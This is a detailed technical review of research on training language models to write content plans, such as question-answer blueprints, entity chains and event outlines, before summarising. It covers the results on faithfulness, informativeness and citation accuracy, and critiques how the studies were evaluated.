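A blueprint is a content plan in the form of an ordered list of questions, each with a short answer. Narayan and colleagues wanted models to learn to write one before the summary, but summarisation datasets contain only sources and human-written summaries. They therefore wrote a program that starts from each reference summary and works back to a plan for it. A training example that was a pair (d, s), a source and its summary, becomes (d, b, s), where the blueprint b is

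b = (q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂), …, (qₘ, aₘ)

### Generating and checking the questions

The program first uses spaCy, a text-analysis library, to find the names and simple noun phrases in the reference summary, which serve as possible answers. A language model then writes a question for each one. Narayan and colleagues made this model by training the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 on SQuAD, a collection of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD is usually used to train models to answer questions, but they trained theirs to produce the question from a passage and an answer.

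This gives far too many question-answer pairs. Some are wrong, and many are near-duplicates because "the Ford Mustang", "Ford Mustang" and "Mustang" each get a question. Three filters reduce the list.

The first, a round-trip check, comes from *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* by Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), who needed artificial questions to train question-answering systems. In their example, a passage includes the fact that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903. One model picks "1903" as an answer, and a second writes the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third model answers that question from the passage without receiving the original answer. It also gives 1903, so the program keeps the question and answer. If the answers had differed, the program would have discarded the pair.

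The check is noisy. Alberti and colleagues read 46 question-answer pairs that had passed and found 39% correct, compared with 16% of 44 that had failed. Their models were older and worked from longer passages, and the blueprints seem to contain far fewer errors. Annotators who compared blueprints with the reference summaries found that 2% to 4% of the pairs contradicted the summary, depending on the dataset, and another 2% to 5% were not in it.

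The second filter, Rheme, is named after the linguistic term for the new information in a sentence, which tends to come after what the reader already knows. The program splits the summary into propositions, which are parts of sentences that each make one claim. It cuts at punctuation, at words such as "and" and "who", and at some prepositions, such as "by". In each proposition, it keeps only the question whose answer is furthest to the right. If several answers end at the same point, it keeps the question with the longest answer.

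The third filter, Coverage, removes overlapping questions. The program starts with all the words in the summary and selects the question-answer pair that shares the most words with them. It removes the shared words and repeats this with the remaining words until none are left or no pair shares any of them. It then sorts the selected pairs by the position of their answers in the summary.

### From 18 pairs to four

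Narayan and colleagues illustrate the filters with a two-sentence summary about the Shelby Mustang, a high-performance version of the Ford Mustang. Shelby American built the car from 1965 to 1968, and Ford built it in 1969 and 1970. Ford revived the Shelby name for a new model after a new generation of the Mustang appeared in 2005.

The question writer produces 18 pairs, and the round-trip check removes two. One gives 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the car, but the right answer is 1968. In the other, the question is what event in 2005 led to the revival, and the answer is only "the introduction", which is incomplete.

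Rheme then reduces the remaining 16 pairs to six, one for each proposition.

| Proposition | Question | Answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the Ford Mustang | The Shelby Mustang is a high performance variant of what? | the Ford Mustang | Removed |
| Built by Shelby American | Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968? | Shelby American | Removed |
| Years at Shelby American | During what years was the Shelby Mustang built by Shelby American? | 1965 to 1968 | Kept |
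| Years at Ford | Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970? | Ford | Kept |
| New generation | In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced? | 2005 | Kept |
| Revival of the name | What was the Shelby Mustang revived as? | a new high-performance model | Kept |

The second and third questions contain the same facts with the question and answer exchanged, so Coverage needs only one of them. It is harder to explain why the first question was removed, because it is the only one of the six containing the word "variant" and the rule as described would eventually select it. The actual program must differ in some detail, perhaps by ignoring pairs that add only a word or two. The splitting rules are also looser than they sound, since the last proposition in the example still contains a comma, an "and" and a "by". Anyone rebuilding the method would have to make some of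 these choices themselves.

The finished blueprint also puts the question about Ford before the one about 1965 to 1968, although the summary covers these topics in the opposite order. The program probably found the word "Ford" in "Ford Mustang" at the start of the summary.

The four remaining pairs leave out the summary's main claim, that the car is a high-performance version of the Ford Mustang. Such gaps are common. Annotators rated how much information the reference summaries contained beyond their blueprints, from 1 (none) to 3 (a lot). The averages for the three datasets were 1.39, 1.88 and 2.02. A model trained on these examples therefore also learns to write content that isn't in its plan.

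### Three ways to use the plan

Narayan and colleagues built three planners from the 3-billion-parameter LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs. Each can read up to 4,096 tokens and write up to 512. The training data came from AQuaMuSe (answers to search queries, based on several web pages), WikiCatSum (openings of Wikipedia articles, also based on web pages) and SummScreen-FD (recaps of television episodes, based on transcripts). The table gives the average size of the blueprints and how much they lengthen a model's output.

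| Dataset | Question-answer pairs | Words in summary | Words in blueprint and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 8.2 | 114 | 273 |
| WikiCatSum | 9.6 | 116 | 291 |
| SummScreen-FD | 28.1 | 127 | 598 |

The **single-pass model** reads the source and writes the whole blueprint, then the summary, with a label before each. It works like FROST but uses question-answer pairs instead of an entity chain. Each word of the summary can therefore depend on the source, the complete plan and the summary so far. For the Eiffel Tower item, the training target might be "strike over pay; What closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday?; Thursday morning; When did the tower reopen?" followed by the summary.

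The blueprint and the summary share a limit of 512 output tokens, so a long blueprint leaves little room for the summary. An average SummScreen-FD target has 598 words, which exceeds the limit even if every word is a single token. This matters when interpreting the model's faithfulness scores, which can favour short summaries.

The **multi-task model** avoids most of the extra length by leaving the questions out of the plan. It learns two tasks, which training samples equally often, and an instruction before the source indicates which one to do. If a is the list of answers and q the list of questions, the tasks are

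p(a, s | d) = p(a | d) × p(s | a, d)

p(a, q | d) = p(a | d) × p(q | a, d)

To summarise a new document, the model writes the answers and then the summary. In a separate step, it takes those answers as input and writes questions to match. The questions can help a reader understand the plan, but they can't affect the summary because it has already been written. In the Eiffel Tower example, the plan would be only "strike over pay; Thursday morning", which doesn't specify what happened on Thursday.

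Narayan and colleagues blame this lack of detail for an error in a summary of an episode of *CSI*. In the episode, a man is found dead after eating at a restaurant called Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels, but in the multi-task model's summary the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". A question such as "Where had the man been eating?" might have prevented the mistake, though one example can't establish the cause.

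The **iterative model** plans and writes one sentence at a time. If bᵢ is the small blueprint for sentence sᵢ, then each step has the probability

p(bᵢ, sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, d) = p(bᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, d) × p(sᵢ | bᵢ, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, d)

A reference summary with n sentences provides n + 1 training examples, one for each sentence and one that teaches the model to stop. The model receives the earlier sentences as context, but the training loss includes only its predictions for the new plan and sentence, because otherwise the first sentence of every summary would count many times.

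This model never has to fit a full plan and summary into one output, and each sentence comes soon after its own questions and answers. But it has no overall plan, and while planning a sentence it receives the earlier sentences without their question-answer pairs. It generally produced the most repetitive plans of the three models. It is also still vulnerable to exposure bias, since an early mistake could affect later plans and wording.

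The same model name can refer to different designs in different studies. Grenander and colleagues, who rebuilt the method with a different question writer, also trained a "multi-task" model, but theirs learned to write the plan and the summary as separate outputs. When it summarises, it writes no plan first, not even a list of answers.

### Answers before questions

In all of these plans, each answer comes before its question. Narayan and colleagues tested this choice by training single-pass models on AQuaMuSe with different kinds of plan. The scores below measure word overlap (ROUGE) with the reference summary and the reference blueprint.

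| Training plan | Summary | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Question before answer | 48.75 | 39.06 |
| Answer before question | 50.86 | 39.95 |
| Answer first, pairs in random order | 50.79 | 36.08 |
| Answer first, no Rheme filter | 47.16 | 40.70 |
| Answer first, no Coverage filter | 47.02 | 41.37 |
| Answer first, neither filter | 18.05 | 42.54 |

Putting the answer before the question raised the summary's score by about two points. Narayan and colleagues note that the reverse order seems more natural but don't explain the result. One possible explanation is that a model that starts with the question may write one the source doesn't answer. Starting with the answer lets the model pick a phrase from the source and then write a question to fit it, much as the question writer did when it created the training data.

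Without either filter, the score fell to 18.05, probably because the long plans left little room for the summaries. Random order made almost no difference to the summaries, although a blueprint is meant to set the order of the content as well as select it. The model may have worked out a sensible order by itself. None of these scores measures faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of plan leads to fewer unsupported claims.

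### Editing a plan

Because the model writes its plan first, a user can edit the plan and have the model write a new summary from it without retraining. In one example, the single-pass model's plan described the Old English Bulldog as "no longer extinct" and named another extinct breed. A user corrected the first question to "now extinct" and replaced the second question-answer pair with one about what the dogs were bred for. The new summary stated that the breed is extinct and was bred for fighting in public arenas. In another example, deleting most of a plan about Hinduism shortened the summary from four sentences to one.

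*Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a web application. The user types a query, and the system retrieves relevant web pages and displays a plan beside the summary. With the single-pass model, the user can click on question-answer pairs to remove them. When someone asked "Why is the sky blue?", the first pair in the plan was wrong, but an automatic check for missing answers would probably have accepted it because its answer appeared in the retrieved pages. When the user removed the pair, the error disappeared from the summary.

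Users who want to add questions often don't know the answers, so Huot and colleagues trained another model on plans that contain only questions. This makes it easy to ask for new content, but the model may not provide it. In a plan about the Statue of Liberty, a user replaced a question about Gustave Eiffel with one about how the statue was transported to New York. The new summary said that the statue was transported there, but not how. For a query about a *Game of Thrones* actress, a user asked whether she had received any awards and whether she was famous. The model described her critical acclaim and popularity without naming an award.

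A user who checks only the plan can also miss errors in the summary. Before the edit, the Statue of Liberty summary stated that a French marshal, Nicolas Luckner, presented the statue to the American ambassador in 1881. Luckner died in 1794. The plan had questions about who received the statue and in what city, but none about who presented it, so the questions gave no sign of the error. The new summary did not mention Luckner, although the user had changed only the question about Eiffel.

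Huot and colleagues expected people to make better corrections than a program that automatically removes unanswerable question-answer pairs, but they did not measure the effect of human edits, which they left to future work. These examples therefore show that users can influence the summaries, but not how often their edits make the summaries more faithful.

### Plans inherit errors from reference summaries

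The program that builds the training plans uses only the reference summaries, not the sources. Suppose the reference for the Eiffel Tower item is "A strike over pay closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889". The question writer may produce "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" with the answer 1889. The pair passes the round-trip check, which looks for the answer in the reference. Rheme favours it because the year comes last in its proposition, and Coverage favours it because no other question is about the opening. The model then learns to plan for a fact that the item doesn't contain.

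Running the round-trip check on the source as well would remove this pair. But the reference summary would still contain the year, so the model would learn to add it without planning it. A full solution would also have to correct or exclude the reference, as the filtering for FROST did.

The size of the problem depends on the dataset. The XSum references that Maynez and colleagues examined would be a poor basis for plans, but Narayan and colleagues did not train blueprint models on XSum. AQuaMuSe is probably much safer, since only 2% of the words in its references do not appear in the sources.

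SummScreen-FD is more worrying. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *SummScreen*, took its recaps from Wikipedia and TVMaze, a fan-maintained database, and they note that a transcript may omit details that viewers can see on screen. They kept an episode only if more than 85% of the characters in the recap also appeared in the transcript, which helps to confirm that the two describe the same episode but doesn't test the recap's claims. Length adds to the problem on all three datasets. Their sources average between about 7,500 and 13,000 words, but the models read at most 4,096 tokens, so even an accurate reference can lead to questions about text that the model never receives.

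Using a stronger model to write the training plans doesn't remove the weakness if the model works from the same references. Grenander and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write plans made of short event descriptions, giving it the reference summary instead of the story so that the plan would match the summary. They judged more than 98% of the points in a sample of these plans to be faithful, but they checked them against the reference summaries, so any error copied from a reference would have counted as correct.

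Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, trained models to write plans containing only questions and to cite the passages that support each sentence. In one version, a program writes the questions from the reference summary. In the other, it starts from the sources, writing five questions for each passage and discarding those that the reference doesn't answer. The model then learns to copy its plan from the remaining questions. A classifier judged that the cited passages answered 92.3% of the questions in the first model's plans and 98.0% in the second's.

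The better plans did not make the summaries more faithful. The two models scored almost the same on an entailment measure (88.05 and 88.01). This test used AQuaMuSe, where the references probably contain few unsupported details for a plan to copy, so the change might matter more on a dataset like SummScreen-FD. The change also requires more computation, because the program must write questions for every passage, including those the summary won't use.

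Prompting removes the need for training plans. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 write questions about a document, answer them from the document, and then use the answers to help summarise it. Such a plan can't inherit errors from a reference summary, but the model isn't trained to choose the questions a good summary should answer.

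## Do models trained to plan beat models that summarise directly?

Narayan and colleagues compared their blueprint models with a baseline, the same LongT5 model trained to summarise without plans. They trained every model for 50,000 steps with the same input and output limits. LongT5 dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current language models.

### Entailment scores

The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that the source supports, according to an entailment classifier. The last row is for a system that used one model to plan the summary and then another to write it.

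| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 82.52 | 56.11 | 8.40 |
| Single-pass | 83.64 | 60.56 | 8.53 |
| Multi-task | 83.37 | 52.09 | 9.57 |
| Iterative | 84.77 | 64.37 | 20.84 |
| Separate stages | 61.40 | 49.68 | 1.24 |

The iterative model beat the direct baseline by statistically significant margins on all three datasets (2.3, 8.3 and 12.4 percentage points). The other planners were less consistent. The single-pass model scored 1.1 and 4.5 points above the baseline on the first two datasets and about the same on the third. The significance tests compared each model with the best one, so they don't show whether these smaller gains are reliable. The multi-task model, which plans only the answers, scored four points below the baseline on WikiCatSum, so Narayan and colleagues' statement that blueprint models were more factual in all cases doesn't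 hold for every model in their table.

They also trained the original T5, which could read only 1,024 tokens, to summarise directly. Its entailment scores were 70.01, 46.21 and 0.78, and replacing it with LongT5 raised them by 12.5, 9.9 and 7.6 points. On AQuaMuSe and WikiCatSum, this change raised the score more than planning did. Some of the improvement may come from differences other than input length, since T5 also had a shorter output limit.

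Planning and writing in separate stages was worse than not planning. One model wrote a blueprint from the source, and a second wrote the summary from both the source and the blueprint. On AQuaMuSe, this two-stage approach had an entailment score 21 points below the baseline's. Narayan and colleagues blame the blueprints, which had much less in common with the reference blueprints than the other models' did.

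The two-stage system's summaries often followed its poor plans closely. To measure adherence, Narayan and colleagues had a question-answering model answer the plan's questions from the summary, then compared its answers with the plan's. On WikiCatSum, the two-stage system scored 79.5 for adherence, almost the same as the iterative model's 80.4, but it scored 49.7 for entailment while the iterative model scored 64.4. Following a plan closely therefore doesn't make a summary faithful if the plan is bad.

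### The television transcripts

The single-pass model's result on SummScreen-FD is hard to interpret because its plan and summary share a limit of 512 output tokens. Plans average about 471 words in the training data, so a plan could use most or all of the limit before the summary begins.

Narayan and colleagues found that this model's summaries were shorter. For the *CSI* episode about the man in the restaurant, it wrote three sentences, compared with five from the direct baseline and seven from the iterative model. Its entailment score matched the baseline's, but this may mainly reflect the model running out of space.

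The 512-token limit doesn't explain why the iterative model did better than the direct baseline, because a summary without a plan fits easily within it. Unlike the baseline, the iterative model plans and also writes each sentence as a separate output. Narayan and colleagues did not test a model that wrote sentence by sentence without planning, so some of the gain could come from writing that way.

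The classifier rejected almost four in five of even the iterative model's sentences. Some of these sentences were certainly wrong, but the classifier was probably also too strict. Television characters rarely state the plot outright, and a recap such as "Nick and Sara investigate a double murder" may depend on conversations throughout the episode. The classifier scores each chunk of a transcript separately, so it can miss such scattered support. Narayan and colleagues validated the classifier against human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.77, but those ratings were of news summaries. The measure is least well tested on SummScreen-FD, where the study found its largest gain, 12 points.

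### Informativeness and human ratings

A model can become more faithful by leaving things out, so Narayan and colleagues also measured informativeness. They took the questions from each reference summary's blueprint and checked how well a question-answering model could answer them from the generated summary. The direct baseline scored highest on every dataset, at 39.2, 23.0 and 7.6. The best planner scored 37.9, 20.6 and just under 7.6, and none of these differences was significant. Some planners did clearly worse, such as the iterative model, which scored 18.8 on WikiCatSum, so its more faithful summaries contained less of the references' content.

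These results don't support the paper's conclusion that blueprint models are "inherently more informative" than models without a plan. At best, planning improved the entailment score without a significant loss of information, as it did for the iterative model on SummScreen-FD. The informativeness measure has a weakness, though, because it penalises a summary for omitting details in the reference even when the source doesn't support them.

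In the first of three human studies, trained annotators compared summaries of 100 examples from each dataset. They saw summaries from three systems at a time and chose the best, considering its fluency and how its content compared with the reference summary. The table gives the percentage of times each system came first.

| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 49 | 35 | 42 |
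| Single-pass | 39 | 40 | 26 |
| Multi-task | 39 | 37 | 39 |
| Iterative | 30 | 28 | 44 |

No planner was significantly better than the direct baseline on any dataset. On AQuaMuSe, the iterative model had the highest entailment score but was significantly worse than the baseline. Readers who did not check its summaries against the source would therefore often have preferred the baseline's.

In the second study, annotators also rated the plans. They found the single-pass model's plans the most coherent, which makes sense because it writes the whole plan at once. The iterative model's plans were the least coherent of the three and the most redundant, with redundancy rates of 40% on AQuaMuSe, 31% on WikiCatSum and 82% on SummScreen-FD. Narayan and colleagues describe these as percentages of question-answer pairs, but the rate for blueprints made from the SummScreen-FD references was 96%, so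 the figures may instead count plans with at least one redundant pair. The model with the most faithful summaries therefore had the worst plans by these criteria. If planning explains its success, the benefit probably comes from having a few relevant questions just before each sentence rather than from a good outline of the whole summary.

The third study was about adherence. Annotators checked whether each question-answer pair in a plan appeared in the summary.

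| Model | Pairs missing, AQuaMuSe (%) | Pairs missing, WikiCatSum (%) | Pairs missing, SummScreen-FD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 6.3 | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Multi-task | 13.2 | 5.8 | 63.0 |
| Iterative | 5.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |

The multi-task model writes its questions only after the summary, which may be why so many of them didn't match it. On AQuaMuSe, another 13.6% of its pairs contradicted the summary, compared with 2.5% for the iterative model. All three models also added information that wasn't in their plans, averaging between 1.5 and 2.6 on a scale from 1 (nothing new) to 3 (a lot).

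None of these studies asked people to compare a summary with its source. Narayan and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect annotators to read whole transcripts. The only evidence that blueprints improved faithfulness in these experiments therefore comes from the entailment classifier.

### Planning with citations

A summary that cites its sources is easier to check, because readers need to read only the cited passages. Fierro and colleagues compared their two models that plan with questions, one that generates the questions and one that copies them, with a model that cites passages without planning. All three were versions of LongT5 that answered search queries from ten web passages.

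A sentence can be faithful but cite the wrong passage. This happens if the second passage says that the Eiffel Tower reopened on Thursday but the summary cites the third. Fierro and colleagues therefore measured both faithfulness and citation accuracy. The table gives percentages of sentences in summaries from the AQuaMuSe test set.

| Measure | No plan | Generated questions | Copied questions |
|---|---|---|---|
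| Supported by the passages (classifier) | 86.7 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Supported by the cited passages (classifier) | 72.6 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Fully supported by the cited passages (people) | 46.9 | 49.4 | 58.3 |
| Unsupported by the cited passages (people) | 46.9 | 43.6 | 36.9 |

The gains in faithfulness were small. The difference in the first row is about 1.3 points, or roughly one sentence in 75. Among models trained without citations, planning added about 0.7 points. These gains are smaller than the iterative model's on the same dataset, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Fierro and colleagues used a single-pass design and selected the passages differently.

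Human raters found a much larger benefit from copied questions than the classifier did. They rated 58.3% of the sentences from the model that used copied questions as fully supported, significantly more than for either of the other models. The human ratings are especially useful because Fierro and colleagues used the classifier both to add citations to the training summaries and to score the results, so the models had learned to cite passages that this particular classifier would accept. However, the human study covered only 50 queries, and the annotators agreed with one another about 70% of the time.

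The model that copied its questions had an advantage besides its plan. Its input included ready-made questions for each passage, which may have helped it identify the important content, while the model without a plan received only the passages. A fairer comparison would give both models the same questions and have only one write a plan. The model that generated its own questions did not receive the ready-made ones, and people rated its citations only 2.5 points higher than those of the model without a plan.

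Fierro and colleagues also tried putting the citations in the plan, after each question, instead of in the summary. The cited passages then answered slightly more of the generated questions (93.7%, up from 92.3%), but the share of summary sentences that the classifier judged to be supported by those passages fell from 74.2% to 61.5%. Even if a passage answers the question, the model may add something from elsewhere when it writes the sentence, so someone who checks the plan's sources still needs to check the summary.

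Fierro and colleagues tested whether the skill transferred by running the model that planned with generated questions, without further training, on ALCE, a benchmark made from three other question sets. They compared it with systems that prompted larger models, including a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. On 100 examples, people judged that the citations fully supported 88.1% of the planner's sentences, 76.5% of ChatGPT's and 44.0% of those by Vicuna-13B, an open model. The planner's answers were less complete, though, and contained only 5.2% of the expected claims on questions that needed long explanations.

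This comparison can't isolate the effect of planning, because the planner was trained on thousands of answers with citations, whereas the other models had only instructions and a few examples. Fierro and colleagues suspect that this training explains the better citations. They did not run the benchmark on a LongT5 model trained to cite without a plan, which would have settled the question.

### Plans made of names and medical terms

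Few other studies compare the faithfulness of a trained planner with that of a direct baseline. *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) planned with clauses from the source but evaluated the choice of content, not faithfulness. *Socratic Pretraining* (Pagnoni, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt question-answer blueprints for meeting transcripts but reported no factuality scores, because the measures had been developed for news and had not been systematically tested on long documents or dialogue.

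Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) did ask people about faithfulness in *μPLAN*. Their system reads a Wikipedia article in one language and writes the article's opening paragraph in another. Before writing the paragraph, it generates an entity chain like FROST's, but with each name in both languages, such as "Japan & Japon". The names come from Wikidata, a multilingual database. The model was mT5, with 3.7 billion parameters, and the languages were English, Czech, German and French.

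Bilingual raters compared the planner's summaries with a direct baseline's for 100 articles in each of three language pairs, all from English. They judged whether all the information in each summary came from the article. The planner won 13.3% of these comparisons and lost 7.0%, a significant difference. Raters also found its summaries more informative (20.0% wins and 11.7% losses). This is the most direct human evidence that training a model to plan can improve faithfulness, although about 80% of the faithfulness comparisons were ties.

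Entailment scores were also higher with planning, with the average for summaries of English articles rising from 41.8 to 47.4. More than half of that gain came from French, where the score rose by 11.9 points, compared with 2.6 to 4.1 for the other languages. When Huot and colleagues left the English-to-French examples out of training, the planner's advantage in French was only 0.5 points, so the benefit's size seems to depend heavily on the training data.

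For summaries in English, planning raised the average score from 37.4 to 43.0, but two systems that used machine translation and no plan scored higher. One translated the article before summarising it and scored 48.9, and the other translated the finished summary and scored 44.7. Huot and colleagues suggest that the 48.9 is partly an artefact, because translation can drop information and the classifier works better when both texts are in English.

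They also changed the plans to find out which features mattered. Shuffling the names lowered the score for summaries of English articles by only 1.1 points, and removing a fifth of the names from the training plans had almost no effect. Plans with names only in the source language worked as well as bilingual ones, so the benefit doesn't come from giving the model the correct translations. Naming the main subjects first seems to help even when the list is incomplete or in the wrong order.

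But the choice of names in a plan can also make summaries less faithful. When Huot and colleagues replaced the model's own plans with plans from the reference summaries, the ROUGE-L score rose from 38.3 to 48.3, while the entailment score fell from 47.4 to 40.8, slightly below the direct baseline's. The references are real Wikipedia introductions, and in an earlier study, people found that the articles supported only 60% to 78% of the references' sentences. If a plan names something missing from the article, the model is more likely to write about it, which makes the summary more like the reference and less faithful.

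Accurate names matter even more in hospital summaries, because an invented drug or diagnosis could harm a patient. In *SPEER*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) trained two open models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, to summarise hospital stays from clinical notes. They trained the models on about 167,000 admissions and tested them on three sets of about 1,000. A much smaller model first selects the important problems, treatments and tests, and a program marks them in the notes. Before writing each sentence, the summariser lists the marked terms it will use.

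The main measure was the share of medical terms in a summary that had no match or synonym in the notes. For Mistral, the average across the three test sets was 12.6% without guidance and 7.8% with the full system. Listing the selected terms in the prompt, without marking them in the notes or planning each sentence, raised the average to 15.1%. Adams and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the list and neglected how the notes used the terms.

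They also added the parts of the system one at a time, using Zephyr and one of the test sets. ClinDistill is an automatic measure of faithfulness for hospital summaries, and higher scores are better.

| Version | Terms missing from the notes (%) | ClinDistill |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 17.6 | 0.570 |
| Selected terms listed in the prompt | 15.2 | 0.554 |
| Selected terms marked in the notes | 14.7 | 0.673 |
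| Marked terms, with a plan before each sentence | 12.2 | 0.666 |

The last two rows are the best test of planning, because both versions received the same marked notes and only one wrote a plan. Planning reduced the rate of missing terms by 2.5 points, a little under half of the total improvement. It did not improve the ClinDistill score, which rose only when the terms were marked in the notes.

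The two measures can disagree because the first checks only whether a term occurs in the notes. If a doctor stopped a drug and the summary says the patient still takes it, the drug's name will match and the error won't count. A planner that copies marked terms should do well on such a measure, since its plan consists of the terms being checked. Adams and colleagues relied on automatic scores and did not have clinicians check the summaries for such errors.

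## Why did planning bring no clear gain on long stories?

Narayan and colleagues thought it unrealistic to have people read whole television transcripts, so nobody checked their summaries against the sources. Grenander and colleagues read each short story in their study, checked the summaries against it claim by claim, and found no clear gain in faithfulness from planning. Grenander's doctoral thesis, *Explicit Discourse Modelling for Coreference and Summarization* (2025), describes the same experiments in more detail.

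### Plans made of events

The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on two datasets. SummScreen-FD contains the television transcripts from the blueprint study. SQuALITY contains short stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and four human-written summaries of each story.

The researchers suspected that blueprints were a poor fit for stories. Most of the questions in a blueprint ask for a name, a date or a quantity, but a summary may also need to explain why a character felt abandoned. They therefore designed an event outline, a numbered list of short sentences that each describe one event. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the outlines used for training. For a SQuALITY story in which Captain Linden explores a planet, one point in the outline is that a guard named Gravgak knocks him unconscious. A third kind of plan adds question-answer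 pairs to the outline, such as how long Linden was unconscious (a few weeks).

The table gives the average size of the training plans. For comparison, the reference summaries average 591 tokens on SQuALITY and 141 on SummScreen-FD.

| Plan | SQuALITY | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 5.5 pairs, 104 tokens | 2.4 pairs, 26 tokens |
| Event outline | 12.2 points, 213 tokens | 6.7 points, 111 tokens |
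| Outline with questions | 16.1 points, 271 tokens | 7.9 points, 127 tokens |

Grenander and colleagues trained a single-pass model and a multi-task model on each of three kinds of plan. The multi-task models write no plan when they summarise, so only three of the six planning models produced a plan before the summary.

### Checking the summaries by hand

Two of the researchers evaluated summaries of five SQuALITY stories. They scored each atomic claim for faithfulness and each plan point for adherence. Coverage is the share of the story's main events that the summary includes. In the last row, the model received plans from Claude instead of using its own.

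| System | Faithfulness (%) | Coverage (%) | Adherence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 75.33 | 46.82 | – |
| Blueprint, single-pass | 67.99 | 36.82 | 70.00 |
| Blueprint, multi-task | 78.41 | 56.36 | 14.00 |
| Event outline, single-pass | 74.09 | 43.15 | 91.68 |
| Event outline, multi-task | 74.15 | 57.01 | 71.92 |
| Outline with questions, single-pass | 71.26 | 37.71 | 97.78 |
| Outline with questions, multi-task | 77.39 | 64.10 | 64.79 |
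| Event outline, supplied by Claude | 84.57 | 74.19 | 87.77 |

All three models that wrote their own plan before the summary were less faithful than the direct baseline. The two that scored above it were multi-task models. (The study's text gives 77% as the highest score for a planner, but the 6.16-point lead that it reports for supplied plans matches the table's 78.41%.)

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Grenander counted 34 unsupported claims out of 144 for the direct baseline, 32 out of 146 for the multi-task blueprint model, and 33 out of 147 for the multi-task model trained on outlines with questions. Even if every claim were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two of these systems would be about ten percentage points. Errors within one story are probably related, which would make the real margin wider, so the study can't rule out a moderate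 gain or loss from planning.

The researchers were also judging their own systems. To test their consistency, both rated all eight summaries of one story. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement), but that figure pools all the measures. Both researchers also worked from the same list of claims, so the test doesn't show whether they would have divided the summaries into claims the same way.

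The differences in coverage are larger. The multi-task models included more of the main events than the direct baseline, and the single-pass models included fewer. One reason the single-pass models included fewer is that they had 768 tokens for the plan and summary together. For SQuALITY, an average event outline and reference summary total about 804 tokens, or about 862 in the version with questions. The single-pass blueprint model also sometimes wrote a summary that nearly copied its question-answer pairs.

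### Faithful to a faulty plan

The single-pass models trained on event outlines followed them closely, with adherence above 90%. Grenander and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to errors in the plans, which they say were about as common as errors in the summaries. They don't report an error rate for the plans, so this explanation rests on their reading of the output.

In the story about Linden, the outline passed one error on to the summary and didn't prevent another. Gravgak knocks out Linden, who then spends weeks recovering. In its outline, the single-pass model wrote that Campbell was injured and nursed back to health, and it repeated the mistake in its summary. It also wrote in the summary that Gravgak was killed, which doesn't happen in the story and wasn't in the outline.

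Question-answer pairs had similar problems. The multi-task blueprint model's plan for this story gave "Serpent River" as the name of the planet. The model's summary correctly used the name for the object on the surface, presumably because the model generated the summary without the plan. Checking whether the answer occurs in the source would not have caught the plan's error, because the story contains the words "Serpent River".

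Grenander groups the errors into wrong characters, events that never happened, and events in the wrong order. An event outline is supposed to settle all of these in advance. Although the outline is shorter than the summary, the model still has to work out who did what and when to write it correctly. If it could do that reliably, it would make fewer such errors in an ordinary summary too.

### The automatic measures disagreed

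Grenander and colleagues turned to human evaluation because the automatic measures gave conflicting results. These are the scores on SQuALITY. QAFactEval uses a different scale from the other two measures.

| System | AlignScore | QAFactEval | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 53.22 | 1.83 | 66.3 |
| Blueprint, single-pass | 57.30 | 1.75 | 63.4 |
| Blueprint, multi-task | 53.85 | 1.76 | 67.4 |
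| Event outline, single-pass | 52.38 | 1.63 | 61.3 |
| Event outline, multi-task | 52.25 | 1.78 | 66.1 |
| Outline with questions, single-pass | 51.86 | 1.96 | 57.8 |
| Outline with questions, multi-task | 54.39 | 2.21 | 67.1 |
| Event outline, supplied by Claude | 50.04 | 1.97 | 71.9 |

Human evaluators rated the single-pass blueprint model the least faithful and the model with supplied plans the most faithful, but AlignScore ranked the single-pass model highest and the model with supplied plans lowest. Researchers relying on AlignScore alone would have concluded that blueprints improved faithfulness and that better plans reduced it.

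FineSurE matched the human faithfulness scores much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight systems, compared with 0.50 for QAFactEval and −0.21 for AlignScore. This is weak validation, because the human scores cover only five stories. Grenander and colleagues distrusted FineSurE because the judge they used for it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave its own summaries 91.8, far above every other system's score. Language models tend to favour their own output, which is a good reason to ignore Claude's score but matters less when comparing summaries that Phi-3.5-mini wrote using its own plans.

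On SummScreen-FD, the single-pass blueprint model beat the direct baseline on all three measures, by 49.2 to 45.3 on AlignScore, 1.88 to 1.82 on QAFactEval and 55.8 to 44.0 on FineSurE. But its summaries were very short, which Grenander and colleagues suspect inflated the FineSurE score, and its word overlap with the references (ROUGE-1) fell from 31.5 to 26.6. The researchers did not check any summaries from this dataset by hand.

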